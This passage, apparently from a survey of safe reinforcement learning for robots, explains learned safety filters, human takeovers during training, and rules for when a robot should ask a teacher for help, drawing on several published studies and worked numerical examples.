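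The guarantee does not hold for states that nobody has labelled. Chirra and colleagues also point out that overestimating a state's cost has different consequences from underestimating it. If the estimate is too high, the agent avoids the state and never gets the labels that would correct it. If it is too low, the agent goes there and gets new labels, but a real robot could have an accident in the process.

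In 7 of 11 simulated benchmark tasks, the agent earned at least about 80% of the reward earned by the best agent that knew the true cost. Chirra and colleagues also used costs learned with a simple simulated robot to train a simulated four-legged one, which did about as well as when trained with the true costs.

A script with access to the true cost provided all the labels in these experiments, so they don't test how the method copes with human mistakes. The amount of labelling needed depended on the task. When the robot had to circle inside a boundary, about 890 labels were enough, one per attempt. For a task with small obstacles, the script labelled every step of 7,892 attempts, each 1,000 steps long. At 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need 73 days without a break to do the same, although they could probably go faster by marking whole stretches of video.

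*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removed the need to know the limit b. The teacher only accepts or rejects an attempt, or part of one. A network then estimates how much each step reduced the chance that the attempt was still acceptable. If a step multiplies that chance by 0.99, its cost is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01. If it multiplies the chance by 0.2, the cost is about 1.6. The resulting policies kept the true cost within the hidden limit in all eight main simulated tasks. Policies from Chirra's method, which was given the limit, did so in seven.

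Low and colleagues also ran a small test in which a person labelled 100 attempts for each training run, judging whether a simulated running robot fell within 150 steps. TraCeS again produced fewer violations than Chirra's method. This is encouraging, but a fall is one of the easiest failures to judge.

### Learned blockers on physical robots

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a learned blocker for a real robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. They recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 in which a person deliberately spilled the sweets, and labelled the images that showed a spill. They used the recordings to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action, and the labels to train a classifier to recognise a spill.

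This blocker can also handle dangers that are no longer avoidable at the last moment. It gives each state z a safety value:

$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\big\}$$

Here ℓ(z) is the classifier's output, positive for a safe state and negative for a failure, and z′ is the predicted next state. The safety value V is the lowest value of ℓ on the best path the robot can still take. Suppose the parcel robot is 30 cm from the stairs and needs 40 cm to stop. It has not fallen, so ℓ is positive, but every path from here leads to a fall, so V is negative. The blocker stops the robot before it gets that close, because it checks the value of the state the proposed action would lead to. In a simulated task with blocks that could topple, the safety value flagged the failure at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier alone detected it at step 28, when they had fallen.

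On the real arm, the team tested the blocker with a policy that tended to grasp the bag by the wrong end. Over 15 successful grasps with the blocker and 15 without, the number of attempts with a spill fell by 63.6%, which is consistent with a drop from 11 to 4. The remaining spills were also much smaller, and all but one were under 5% of the bag. The blocker did not interfere with a second policy that already grasped the bag safely.

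The simulated task with the blocks also shows how sensitive a threshold can be. Nakamura and colleagues compared their blocker with an older type that blocks any action whose risk is above a chosen level.

| Protection | Attempts with a toppled block | Attempts left unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward only | 36% | 0% |
| Older blocker, risk threshold 0.1 | 28% | 4% |
| Older blocker, risk threshold 0.05 | 22% | 70% |
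| Nakamura and colleagues' blocker | 20% | 0% |

Unfamiliar situations are also a problem for this kind of blocker. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a real robot arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower. A blocker that did not account for its own uncertainty classified unfamiliar actions as safe, and the attempt failed. A version that classified high uncertainty as a danger in itself had fewer failures.

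False alarms can also occur when the network gives a safe state and an unsafe one the same internal representation, because no threshold can then separate them. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three designs and finds that the one with a separate network for representing safety blocks the fewest safe actions.

A designer can also set the threshold to achieve a chosen miss rate. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, had a person watch simulated drone flights and stop each one when it became unsafe. In the simplest version, the program flags the states where the person stopped a flight and measures the distance from each flagged state to the nearest other one. With 19 flagged states and a target of at most 10% missed dangers, it uses the 18th smallest distance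 as its threshold. It raises an alarm whenever the drone comes within that distance of any flagged state.

The target miss rate holds on average if future failures resemble the flagged ones. In a simulation where all the flagged flights started on one side of a room, the program missed more dangers as more flights started on the other side. The number of flagged states also limits how low the target can go. With 25 flagged states, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 26, or about 4%.

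For the physical test, one researcher watched 100 simulated flights and flagged 52. The real drone then made 30 flights with a backup controller that took over when the program predicted danger. It flew higher above a table and no longer went through a ladder. The researchers compared these flights only with simulated flights of the original controller, so the test doesn't measure how much safer the real drone became.

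During these tests, the bag-lifting arm's policies imitated demonstrations and the drone planned its path with a model, so neither robot was learning by reinforcement. The tests show that a blocker trained on human labels can protect a real robot whose policy is fixed. A robot that is still exploring will keep running into situations that the labels don't cover. For such robots, researchers have mostly relied on a person who takes over the controls.

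## Taking over a real robot and learning from the takeover

When a robot arm receives ten commands a second, a person can't check each one in advance, so the teacher lets the robot move and takes the controls when something starts to go wrong.

Suppose the parcel robot chooses an action ten times a second and starts to drift towards the stairs. After a second the teacher grabs a joystick, steers the robot back to the middle of the landing in 20 steps, and lets go. The agent can use the teacher's actions as examples of how to get back from the edge, treat the takeover as a punishment, or learn to predict where the teacher will step in next time and stay away from there. Quintía's robot learned only from the punishment.

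### Example actions for a robot arm

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the best-known system that learns from the teacher's actions, HIL-SERL. It trains robot arms that see through cameras. A new task goes through these steps:

1. A person steers the arm and collects about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of everything else, which takes around five minutes. A neural network learns from them to recognise success. This *success detector* supplies the reward, which is positive when the task is complete and zero otherwise.
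2. The person performs the task 20 to 30 times. The program puts these demonstrations into a *replay buffer*, a store of experience from which the agent keeps learning. A second buffer starts empty.
3. The arm practises while the person watches, ready to take over with a SpaceMouse, a joystick that moves in three dimensions.
4. The program stores the person's actions in both buffers and the agent's own actions only in the second.
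5. For every update, the agent draws half of its data from each buffer.

The last two steps of the method give the person's actions extra weight. If the first buffer holds 3,000 steps and the second holds 30,000, the agent trains on each takeover step 11 times as often as on one of its own, ten times through the first buffer and once through the second.

The agent feeds these actions into an update much like the one for Q-learning rather than simply copying them, so an action gets a high value only if it leads to success. If success earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is 0.97, as in several of the tasks, an action that leads to success in 20 steps has a value of 0.97¹⁹, or about 0.56, and one that leads to success in 10 steps has a value of about 0.76. The agent will therefore switch to a faster method than the teacher's if it finds one.

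In tests without human help, HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 attempts at each of the 12 tasks below. For most tasks, Luo and colleagues compared it with HG-DAgger, which imitates the person's corrections. They trained both methods with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers.

| Task | Training (hours) | Success of imitation (%) | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
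|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Insert a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 | 95 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| Shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77 | 6.5 | 2.7 |
| Shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| Shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 | 41 | 20.3 | 8.8 |
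| Hand an object from arm to arm | 2.5 | 79 | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 | 2 | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | – | – |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

Imitation succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average. For reinforcement learning on real arms, 100 successes in a row is a very strong result, although it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. The tests also stayed close to the training conditions. For the memory card, the arm's starting position varied by 4 cm and its angle by 6 degrees. Luo and colleagues did not test the policies in unstructured environments such as a home.

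When the agent had no takeovers but received 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20, its success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and 0% for the dashboard, but stayed at 100% for the pan. Without demonstrations or takeovers, it never succeeded at any of the three tasks. The Jenga policy also learned without takeovers, because the whip moves too fast for live corrections to be practical. Takeovers made a large difference in the slower, precise tasks, but a person has little chance of preventing an accident during a movement as fast as the whip's.

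The takeover rate, the share of time steps under human control, fell towards zero during training. With HG-DAgger, it did not fall steadily. The team found that the policy improved faster when the person made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore.

Luo and colleagues give very little evidence about accidents. They write that takeovers are crucial when the robot is heading for a state from which it can't recover, but they don't count such moments, or collisions. They do mention that the computer whose parts the robot had assembled still started up afterwards. The person was not the only safeguard, because a low-level controller that limited the arm's commands also protected the hardware in tasks with contact.

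### Fifteen minutes of training for a mobile robot

A delivery robot in a corridor resembles the parcel robot more than an arm bolted to a table does. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) trained a four-wheeled delivery robot and a four-legged robot using only takeovers, with no reward, success detector or earlier training.

While the teacher has control, the policy keeps proposing actions that the robot doesn't carry out. Each step of a takeover therefore gives the program a pair: the teacher's action a_h and the action the robot would have taken, a_n. The program adjusts its value estimates to reduce

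$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

This pushes the value of the teacher's action towards +1 and the value of the overridden action towards −1. If the teacher steers left at the top step while the policy is proposing "forward", the value of "left" rises and the value of "forward" falls. The policy also learns to imitate the teacher directly.

At every step, with or without a takeover, the update moves the value towards the discounted value of the best next action, with no reward added. So if the robot drifts to a spot where the teacher's rescue is worth +1, the drift gets a value just below +1. The agent learns what to do at the edge, but this update does not teach it to stay away.

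Training took 2,000 steps at five steps a second, or about seven minutes of supervision, and less than 15 minutes in total. The delivery robot then had to drive along a corridor using only its camera and depth sensor. Peng and colleagues compared its performance with that of a policy that imitated about 2,000 steps of human driving. The table shows the percentage of 20 attempts that succeeded.

| Test in the corridor | Imitation | With takeovers |
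|---|---|---|
| Drive straight through | 25 | 100 |
| Pass fixed obstacles | 50 | 85 |
| Pass a walking person | 45 | 90 |
| Stop for a person who suddenly appears, then continue | 60 | 100 |

Both robots also learned to follow a walking person at a distance. The four-legged robot succeeded in every test, including sharp turns that were not in its training. The imitating policy always failed on those turns. The delivery robot succeeded in 80 to 100% of attempts, depending on the test.

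These tests are more informative about safety than the robot-arm tests because the robot had to stop for people. But an attempt counted as a failure whether the robot hit something or got stuck, which have very different consequences. Any number of the three failures with fixed obstacles could have been collisions. Peng and colleagues don't report how many collisions happened during training either.

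These methods assume that the teacher's actions are optimal, but *Q-OIL* (2026) gives reason to doubt this. Eight people familiar with remote control supervised a simulated arm on three tasks, and the study used their logs to compare each correction with the action it replaced. Depending on the case, the person's action was better in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections, so a method that always ranks the person's action above the robot's would often have been wrong.

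### A punishment for needing help

People can often see that a robot is making a mistake more easily than they can correct it well. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash. A car that imitates the driver learns to brake at the last moment, but it should learn to avoid getting into that situation.

RLIF, short for "reinforcement learning from intervention feedback", uses only the start of the takeover as its reward:

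$$r_t=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the person takes over right after step } t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The person can then drive the robot for a few steps or return control immediately. The agent stores the person's steps too, but gets no reward for copying them.

With a discount factor of 0.97, the last step before a takeover has a value of −1. At ten steps a second, a step that reliably leads to the takeover has a value of −0.97¹⁰, or about −0.74, if it comes one second earlier, and about −0.22 if it comes five seconds earlier. The parcel robot can therefore learn to turn away well before the point where the teacher grabbed the joystick.

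This objective is almost the same as Quintía's time before failure, but applied with neural networks and camera images. Like Quintía's, it doesn't account for how serious an accident would be and gives the robot no reason to move. The agent learns to avoid takeovers, which is as good as avoiding danger only if the person notices the danger.

RLIF therefore depends on when people step in. Luo and colleagues describe this with a simple model:

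$$P(\text{takeover}\mid s)=\begin{cases}\beta & \text{if } Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{person}})>Q^{\text{ref}}(s,a_{\text{robot}})+\delta\\ 1-\beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Q^ref is the person's own idea of how good an action is, δ is how large a mistake they tolerate, and β is a probability close to 1, such as 0.95. In the earlier example, passing 20 cm from the stairs had a value of 5 and keeping to the far wall had a value of 10. If the robot passes at 20 cm and the person would keep to the wall, the difference is 5. A person with a δ of 3 then takes over with probability 0.95, but a person with a δ of 6 does so with probability 0.05, and the robot may never learn to keep to the wall.

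The model separates judging from driving. The person may know perfectly well that the robot is doing badly without being able to do better. Under this model and some further assumptions, Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one:

$$V^*-V^{\text{RLIF}}\le \min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{person}}\}+\frac{\delta\,\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

V\* is the value of the best policy, V^person is the value of the person's own driving, and V^ref is the value of the policy they have in mind when judging. The number ε measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the person. Suppose V\* is 10, and the person is a good judge (V^ref = 9) but a poor driver (V^person = 2). The first term is then 1 for RLIF but 8 for imitation, because the limit for imitation includes V^person but not V^ref. The last term grows with δ, so a robot with a tolerant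 teacher can end up with a worse policy.

Simulations with artificial teachers are consistent with this. On a two-legged walking robot, one teacher scored only about 20 on a scale where a good policy scores 100. Imitating its corrections scored 12, while RLIF scored 103. When the same teacher stepped in at random moments, RLIF scored only 19 on average, so the useful information was in the timing of the interventions.

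On a real arm with a human teacher, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm of tolerance. It reached 100% success after 20 minutes, including resets and pauses. It also learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success. Luo and colleagues did not measure accidents on the real arm, and they leave the safety of this kind of exploration to future research.

In *Q-OIL*, the robot was making less progress just before takeovers than at other times. The timing of takeovers therefore carried information, which supports part of the model. Participants had been told to step in when the robot was failing or making too little progress, which partly explains this pattern and also means that many takeovers had nothing to do with danger. If the parcel robot hesitates in the middle of the landing and the teacher takes over out of impatience, RLIF penalizes the hesitation just as it penalizes driving towards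 the stairs.

### Credit for the mistake before a rescue

HIL-SERL has the opposite problem, because it rewards success even when the teacher had to rescue the robot first. Suppose the teacher takes over at the edge of the stairs and delivers the parcel in 20 steps. The teacher's first action then has a value of about 0.56. As the policy learns to do the same, the step that brought the robot to the edge gets a value of 0.97 × 0.56, or about 0.54, as if it had been a good move. That value is too high early in training, when the robot can't yet reliably rescue itself. HIL-SERL warns operators not to keep finishing the task for the robot, because this inflates the values and makes training unstable.

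Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, try to remove this undeserved credit. Their method, PACT, first learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate task progress on a scale from 0 to 1. After an attempt with a takeover, it looks for a point where estimated progress dropped by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks the steps from that point until progress resumed or the teacher stepped in.

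PACT then compares the values of the teacher's action and the policy's action at the moment of the takeover. The teacher's should be higher. If the program assigns 0.54 to "forward" and 0.44 to the teacher's "left", the error is 0.10, and PACT subtracts up to that amount from the learning targets of the marked steps. The last marked step loses the full 0.10 and the first loses only 0.005, since an early step is less likely to have caused the takeover. If the program already ranks the two actions correctly, PACT subtracts nothing, even if both values are too high. The policy also learns directly to move towards the teacher's action and away from its own.

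Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real arm.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL (%) | Success, PACT (%) | Takeover rate, HIL-SERL (%) | Takeover rate, PACT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a toaster handle | 85 | 95 | 43.6 | 19.1 |
| Insert a block into a board | 73 | 90 | 45.3 | 32.5 |
| Pick up a toy banana | 67 | 95 | 35.8 | 26.1 |
| Put an aubergine on a plate | 55 | 70 | 54.9 | 36.6 |
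| Move a part between pegs | 10 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 47.2 |
| Average | 58.0 | 82.5 | 47.1 | 32.3 |

Average training time fell from 81 to 63 minutes. When Liu and colleagues removed the correction of the values, success on the insertion task after 30 minutes fell from 90% to 60%. Removing the direct lesson for the policy instead lowered success to 80%.

It is less clear that PACT made the values more accurate. On the marked steps, HIL-SERL's values were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns that the robot and teacher obtained. PACT's values were 0.04 to 0.15 below those returns, and were further off than HIL-SERL's in four of the five tasks. However, the returns include the effect of the teacher's rescue, so PACT's lower values may be closer to what the robot would have achieved alone.

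The table also shows that HIL-SERL doesn't always repeat its perfect scores in another laboratory. The arm, the tasks and the operators were different, and some of these training runs were short, but the results still suggest that success on a new robot may be far below 100%.

*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from another laboratory, also found HIL-SERL slower and less successful than its own method on five real tasks. The method lowers the values of up to ten robot actions taken in the second before each takeover. It also restricts learning mostly to actions similar to those people have taken. The agent reached 90% success in 18 to 63 minutes and finished at 91.7 to 100%.

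*ReF-HIL* lets the operator mark a state as unrecoverable, and the program then gives that state the value of never finishing the task. From such a mark, the parcel robot could learn that it can't finish the task once it slides over the top step, even if earlier rescues nearby had ended well. The mark doesn't measure damage, though, so a fall down the stairs and a parcel wedged in a corner would get the same value.

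### Forecasting the next takeover

If takeovers happen in predictable places, a program can learn to anticipate them. *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) did this with a robot that drove on pavements. Whenever the robot was about to go wrong, a person switched off its autonomy. A neural network learned which actions led to these takeovers, and the robot then planned its path to avoid them. It drove better than robots trained with the imitation and reinforcement learning methods it was compared with.

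Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?*, applied a similar idea to a 16-joint robot hand mounted on an arm. In their system, WHIRL, the teacher moves the arm with a SpaceMouse and the hand with a sensor glove, and presses a foot pedal to take over. The pedal's position labels each time step as human or robot control.

Taking control of a robot hand can itself cause an accident. Suppose a robot finger is bent 40 degrees around a cup while the teacher's gloved finger is bent only 10. If the robot immediately copied the glove, its finger would snap open and drop the cup. WHIRL instead starts from the robot's current position and adds only the movement the teacher makes after pressing the pedal.

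Takeover methods differ in how much of the policy they change, as *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) points out. HIL-SERL and RLIF train the whole policy. WHIRL starts from a *behaviour prior*, a policy copied from 15 to 30 human demonstrations, and leaves it fixed. The agent learns only a correction (the *residual*) that it adds to each action. For the hand, the correction is limited to three patterns of coordinated finger movement, because random changes to 16 separate joints would usually ruin the grip.

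WHIRL also trains a small world model. Given the current state and an action, it predicts the next state, the reward r̂, the probability d̂ that the attempt ends, and the probability p̂ that the teacher will be in control at the next step. Five copies of the part that predicts the next state show how uncertain the model is, because they disagree more in unfamiliar situations. This disagreement is u. The program combines the predictions into a score for each action, the *actor utility*:

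$$J=\hat r-\alpha_d\,\hat d-\alpha_i\,\hat p-\alpha_u\,u$$

The weights are 1 for the attempt ending, 0.4 for a takeover and 1 for uncertainty. Suppose the hand can close quickly or slowly around a toy brick. For both actions, the predicted reward is −0.01, the probability that the attempt ends is 0.02, and the uncertainty is 0.01. The predicted probability of a takeover is 0.6 for the quick grip and 0.1 for the slow one.

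- Quick grip: −0.01 − 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.01 = −0.28
- Slow grip: −0.01 − 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.1 − 0.01 = −0.08

The score pushes the policy towards the slow grip. The ordinary action value also affects the policy, so the robot can still learn to use a quick grip if it clearly leads to more success.

Yin and colleagues deliberately keep the takeover forecast out of the action values. The forecast predicts what one operator will do, which depends on habit and attention as well as on danger. Suppose the parcel robot's teacher is nervous about a harmless doorway and often takes over there. If each predicted takeover counted as a negative reward, the update would spread that penalty back along the whole route to the doorway, and the robot might start to avoid that side of the landing. In WHIRL, the forecast affects only the choice at the doorway. The action values still describe the task, and the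 designer can remove the operator's influence by setting one weight to zero. RLIF does the opposite and learns all its values from takeovers.

The drawback is that the forecast looks only one step ahead, which is 0.05 seconds because the arm takes 20 steps a second. Yin and colleagues argue that it still provides an early warning, because operators usually step in before the actual failure. But if the parcel robot needs a second to stop, the forecast comes too late unless the teacher has been taking over at least a second before failure.

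Another weakness of the published formula is that it multiplies the whole score by a factor that shrinks as the model becomes less certain. With the published settings, the factor is 0.88 when the uncertainty u is 0.01 but only 0.05 when u is 0.06, so the warning about takeovers almost disappears in unfamiliar situations. This protects the policy from bad predictions, but those situations may be where the robot most needs the warning. The uncertainty-aware blocker on the Jenga arm instead treated high uncertainty as a danger.

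### What the forecast added

Yin and colleagues tested four versions of the policy. The first was the behaviour prior alone. The second, an existing method called ResFiT, learned corrections by practising without takeovers. The third added takeovers, and the fourth was WHIRL. In the tests, the operator could stop the robot in an emergency but not help it.

| Task | Behaviour prior | Practice without takeovers | Practice with takeovers | WHIRL |
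|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a cube | 20/30 | 25/30 | 25/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick up a Lego piece | 19/30 | 24/30 | 23/30 | 29/30 |
| Pick up and place an object | 13/30 | 19/30 | 18/30 | 27/30 |
| Pull open a drawer | 11/20 | 14/20 | 15/20 | 19/20 |
| Open a drawer, put an object in, close it | 7/20 | 13/20 | 12/20 | 17/20 |

WHIRL did best on every task. Its lead over practice with takeovers is unlikely to be due to chance for picking and placing (p = 0.008), but this is less certain for the cube and the Lego piece (both p = 0.026). For the two drawer tasks, the lead could well be due to chance (p = 0.091 and 0.078). Yin and colleagues did not adjust these p-values for testing five tasks.

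The two middle columns never differ by more than one attempt, so adding a human teacher to the practice made no visible difference to the final success rate. In the HIL-SERL experiments, by contrast, removing takeovers ruined two of three tasks. The teacher's instructions may explain some of this difference. Yin's operator took over only when the arm was about to leave its workspace or the hand had dropped the object or lost its grip, and gave back control as soon as the problem was over. HIL-SERL's operators also helped when the robot was stuck, which gave the agent more examples of how to do the task. Yin's robot also started with a fairly good policy.

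The team wrote its own version with takeovers, based on the mechanism shared by HIL-SERL and *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, because the published programs were for different robots. This makes the comparison fairer in one way, since all versions used the same hand and the same starting policy. But the comparison can't show that WHIRL beats HIL-SERL at its best.

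WHIRL also needed less help during training. On the drawer task, its takeover rate over the last five episodes was 0.018, 84% lower than the 0.113 for the version without the world model. If all five episodes ran to their full 22.5 seconds, the teacher controlled the robot for about 2 seconds in total with WHIRL and 13 seconds without the world model. On the three picking tasks, both versions eventually needed no help, but WHIRL reached that point sooner.

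To see whether the forecast was responsible, Yin and colleagues set its weight to zero and kept the rest of the world model. On the two tasks they tried, the Lego piece and the drawer, the takeover rate fell more slowly than with the full system. It fell more slowly still when they removed the whole world model. So the forecast seems to help, although part of the improvement comes from the other predictions.

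Each of these results comes from one training run and one operator, who knew which version was running. A second run of the same version might have differed by several attempts. The operator followed a fixed rule, but a person who expects WHIRL to work may wait a moment longer before pressing the pedal, which alone would lower its takeover rate. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast reflects its operator's habits and may need recalibrating for a more cautious operator. Programs that take over in the person's place, such as the one in *UniIntervene++*, would have the same problem if they learned from a single operator.

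### Counting accidents as well as successes

A policy can complete its task more often and still do more damage when it fails. Yin and colleagues count drops, attempts to leave the workspace and timeouts all as failures, so WHIRL's three failures at picking and placing could be three dropped objects or three slow attempts. A low takeover rate is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the robot got into less trouble or that the teacher noticed less of it.

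*HiL-ResRL* (Liu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure. It also trains a residual on top of a fixed policy, here a diffusion policy or a large model that turns images and instructions into actions. A real robot arm had to pick up and place an aviation plug, stand a plug upright, or push plugs into sockets. The fixed policies succeeded in 50 to 80% of attempts. After 40 to 90 minutes of training with a human teacher, the success rate was above 90%.

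During training, the arm stopped automatically if it reached the limit of a joint or pressed too hard against something. On the socket task, this happened 15 times in an hour when the robot practised alone and twice in an hour when a teacher helped. If the stops were independent and equally likely in both cases, a split this favourable to the teacher would occur about once in 850 comparisons. Each stop means that the arm had reached a limit that could damage it, not that anyone was injured or a part broke. The difference in stops is the clearest evidence in these studies that takeovers make learning safer on a real robot.

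The evidence is still limited because the count covers one hour of practice per method on a single task, and several stops in the same hour may have had the same cause. The teacher could also reset the robot when it was stuck or in danger, and the count appears to cover only automatic stops. If so, it leaves out any dangerous moments that ended in a reset. Ending dangerous moments this way would still be a real benefit of having a teacher, but it would be weak evidence that the agent itself had become more careful.

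The way the teacher intervenes also deserves attention. In most takeovers the teacher's command replaces the robot's. In HiL-ResRL, the program adds a scaled-down version of the teacher's command to that of the fixed policy:

$$a=a_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,a_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here λ is between 0 and 1. The teacher doesn't have to do the whole movement, so the work is less tiring. But suppose the fixed policy drives the parcel robot towards the stairs at 10 cm/s, and the teacher pulls back with a command of 20 cm/s. If λ is 0.3, the robot still moves towards the stairs at 4 cm/s. A robot controlled this way needs a separate stop button, and Liu and colleagues gave their teacher a way to trigger an emergency reset.

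A teacher was useful in the socket task because the gripper hid the socket from the cameras. The robot couldn't see when a plug was out of line and might keep pushing, but the teacher could see it from another angle. Adding a force sensor to the agent's inputs raised success from 50% to 93%, because the robot could then feel the misalignment itself.

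## Deciding when the teacher should step in

A takeover prevents an accident only if it starts in time. In most of the experiments so far, a person watched the robot throughout and decided when to take over. The robot could instead ask for help, or a second program could watch it and step in. Singi, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* that a robot makes mistakes if it asks too rarely and overloads the expert if it asks too often.

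### Asking when the choices look equally good

The original ask-for-help algorithms come from a doctoral thesis by Clouse (1996), *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning*. In their survey, García and Fernández describe two versions. In one, the agent asks for help in a fixed percentage of time steps, whatever the situation. In the other, it asks when its highest and lowest action values are close together, which Clouse took as a sign that the agent doesn't know what to do. The agent then carries out the teacher's action as if it had chosen the action itself, and learns from the reward in the usual way.

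Suppose the parcel robot asks whenever the gap is below 0.1. When it first reaches the top step, all three actions have a value of 0, so it asks, and the teacher answers "left". It keeps asking there until later rewards raise the value of "left" above 0.1. By then it no longer needs the teacher there, and it has never fallen.

The rule fails in mazes because one wrong step barely reduces the value the agent can expect. Suppose the exit is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. On a square 20 steps from the exit, a step the right way has a value of 0.99¹⁹, or 0.826. A step the wrong way has a value of 0.99²¹, or 0.810, because the agent can turn round and lose only two steps. The gap is 0.016, and it is below 0.02 everywhere in the maze. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent would keep asking for help at every square, even after learning the maze perfectly. A threshold of 0.01 would work better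 once the agent is trained, but early in learning, the random errors in its estimates are often larger than that, so it might stop asking before it had learned anything.

An agent's values for two actions can be close either because it knows nothing about them or because the choice doesn't matter. Cohn, Durfee and Singh, in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, compared two ways of choosing questions for a human operator. Questions chosen for their expected gain in long-term value tended to be more useful than questions chosen to reduce the agent's uncertainty. A robot using the first strategy would ask about the stairs before asking which side of a doormat to pass.

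### Asking when the place is unfamiliar

People need help most in new situations, and García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on that idea. The agent keeps a memory of states it has been in, with the action it took in each. When it reaches a state s, it measures the distance d to the nearest stored state and compares it with a threshold θ:

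$$\text{risk}(s)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d<\theta\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the risk is 0, the agent repeats the stored action with a little random variation, which is how it explores. If the risk is 1, it does what the teacher advises until it reaches a familiar state again. It adds the new states to its memory only if the whole attempt went about as well as the best one so far. The threshold is the average distance between one state and the next while the teacher performs the task.

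Suppose the parcel robot's state is just its distance from the far wall, and the stairs begin at 75 cm. During the teacher's demonstration, the robot was at 20, 28, 40 and 50 cm. It moved 8, 12 and 10 cm between these points, so θ is 10 cm. At 58 cm, the robot is 8 cm from the nearest stored state and carries on alone. At 63 cm, it is 13 cm away and turns to the teacher for help.

The advice may come too late, as García and Fernández acknowledge in their survey. If the robot needs 20 cm to stop, it has to brake by 55 cm, where the risk is still 0. But it doesn't get advice until 63 cm, when it can no longer stop in time.

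Their later algorithm therefore replaces the jump with an S-shaped curve. The risk becomes the probability that the robot follows the teacher's advice, and it starts to rise before the robot reaches the threshold. The last column of this table uses one possible curve, 1/(1 + e^(−(d − 10)/2)), with d in centimetres.

| Distance from the wall | Distance to nearest stored state | Follows the teacher, original rule | Follows the teacher, graded rule |
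|---|---|---|---|
| 55 cm | 5 cm | Never | 8% of the time |
| 58 cm | 8 cm | Never | 27% |
| 63 cm | 13 cm | Always | 82% |
| 70 cm | 20 cm | Always | 99% |

At 55 cm, where the robot has to brake, it would still follow the teacher only 8% of the time. A flatter curve would raise that figure, but the robot would also call the teacher in places where it is safe.

Adding speed to the description of the state would help more. If the teacher always drove slowly, a fast approach would be unfamiliar even at 40 cm, and the robot would ask while it could still stop. The robot could also ask about a situation before reaching it. The agents that Cohn and colleagues studied could ask which action the operator would prefer in a possible future state.

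García and Fernández tested the original rule only in simulation, with hand-written controllers as teachers, which never get tired and always respond at once. In the first stage, the agent learned to copy the teacher. On a car-parking task, this took 40 to 50 attempts, after which the agent rarely needed the teacher, and the car didn't hit anything.

The collisions came in the second stage, when the agent tried to improve on the teacher. With very small variations in its actions, it had no collisions in 500 attempts but parked little better than the teacher. With variations a hundred times larger, it found a shorter route and earned the most reward, but had 78.8 collisions on average. Asking for help in unfamiliar places therefore did not make it safe to explore with large variations.

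In another test, García and Fernández made the steering less accurate after the agent had learned to copy the teacher. The car then kept hitting the wall, even though the agent had stopped exploring and still handed over to the teacher in every unfamiliar state. The help may have come too late, or the teacher may have been unable to cope with the bad steering.

The rule had a clearer benefit as a way of collecting examples. On a simulated helicopter task, García and Fernández stored everything the teacher did in 100 flights, about 600,000 examples, and the resulting policy kept crashing. An agent that stored only the teacher's answers in unfamiliar states imitated the teacher properly with a memory limited to 49,735 examples. The teacher rarely got into the awkward positions that an imperfect copy gets into, and the agent got the teacher's help in exactly those positions.

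### Asking within a budget

A human teacher can't answer every question, so *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) lets the teacher set how often the robot asks for help, such as on 1% of time steps, and the robot works out when to ask. The robot learns by imitating the teacher rather than by reinforcement, but a reinforcement learner could use the same rule for asking.

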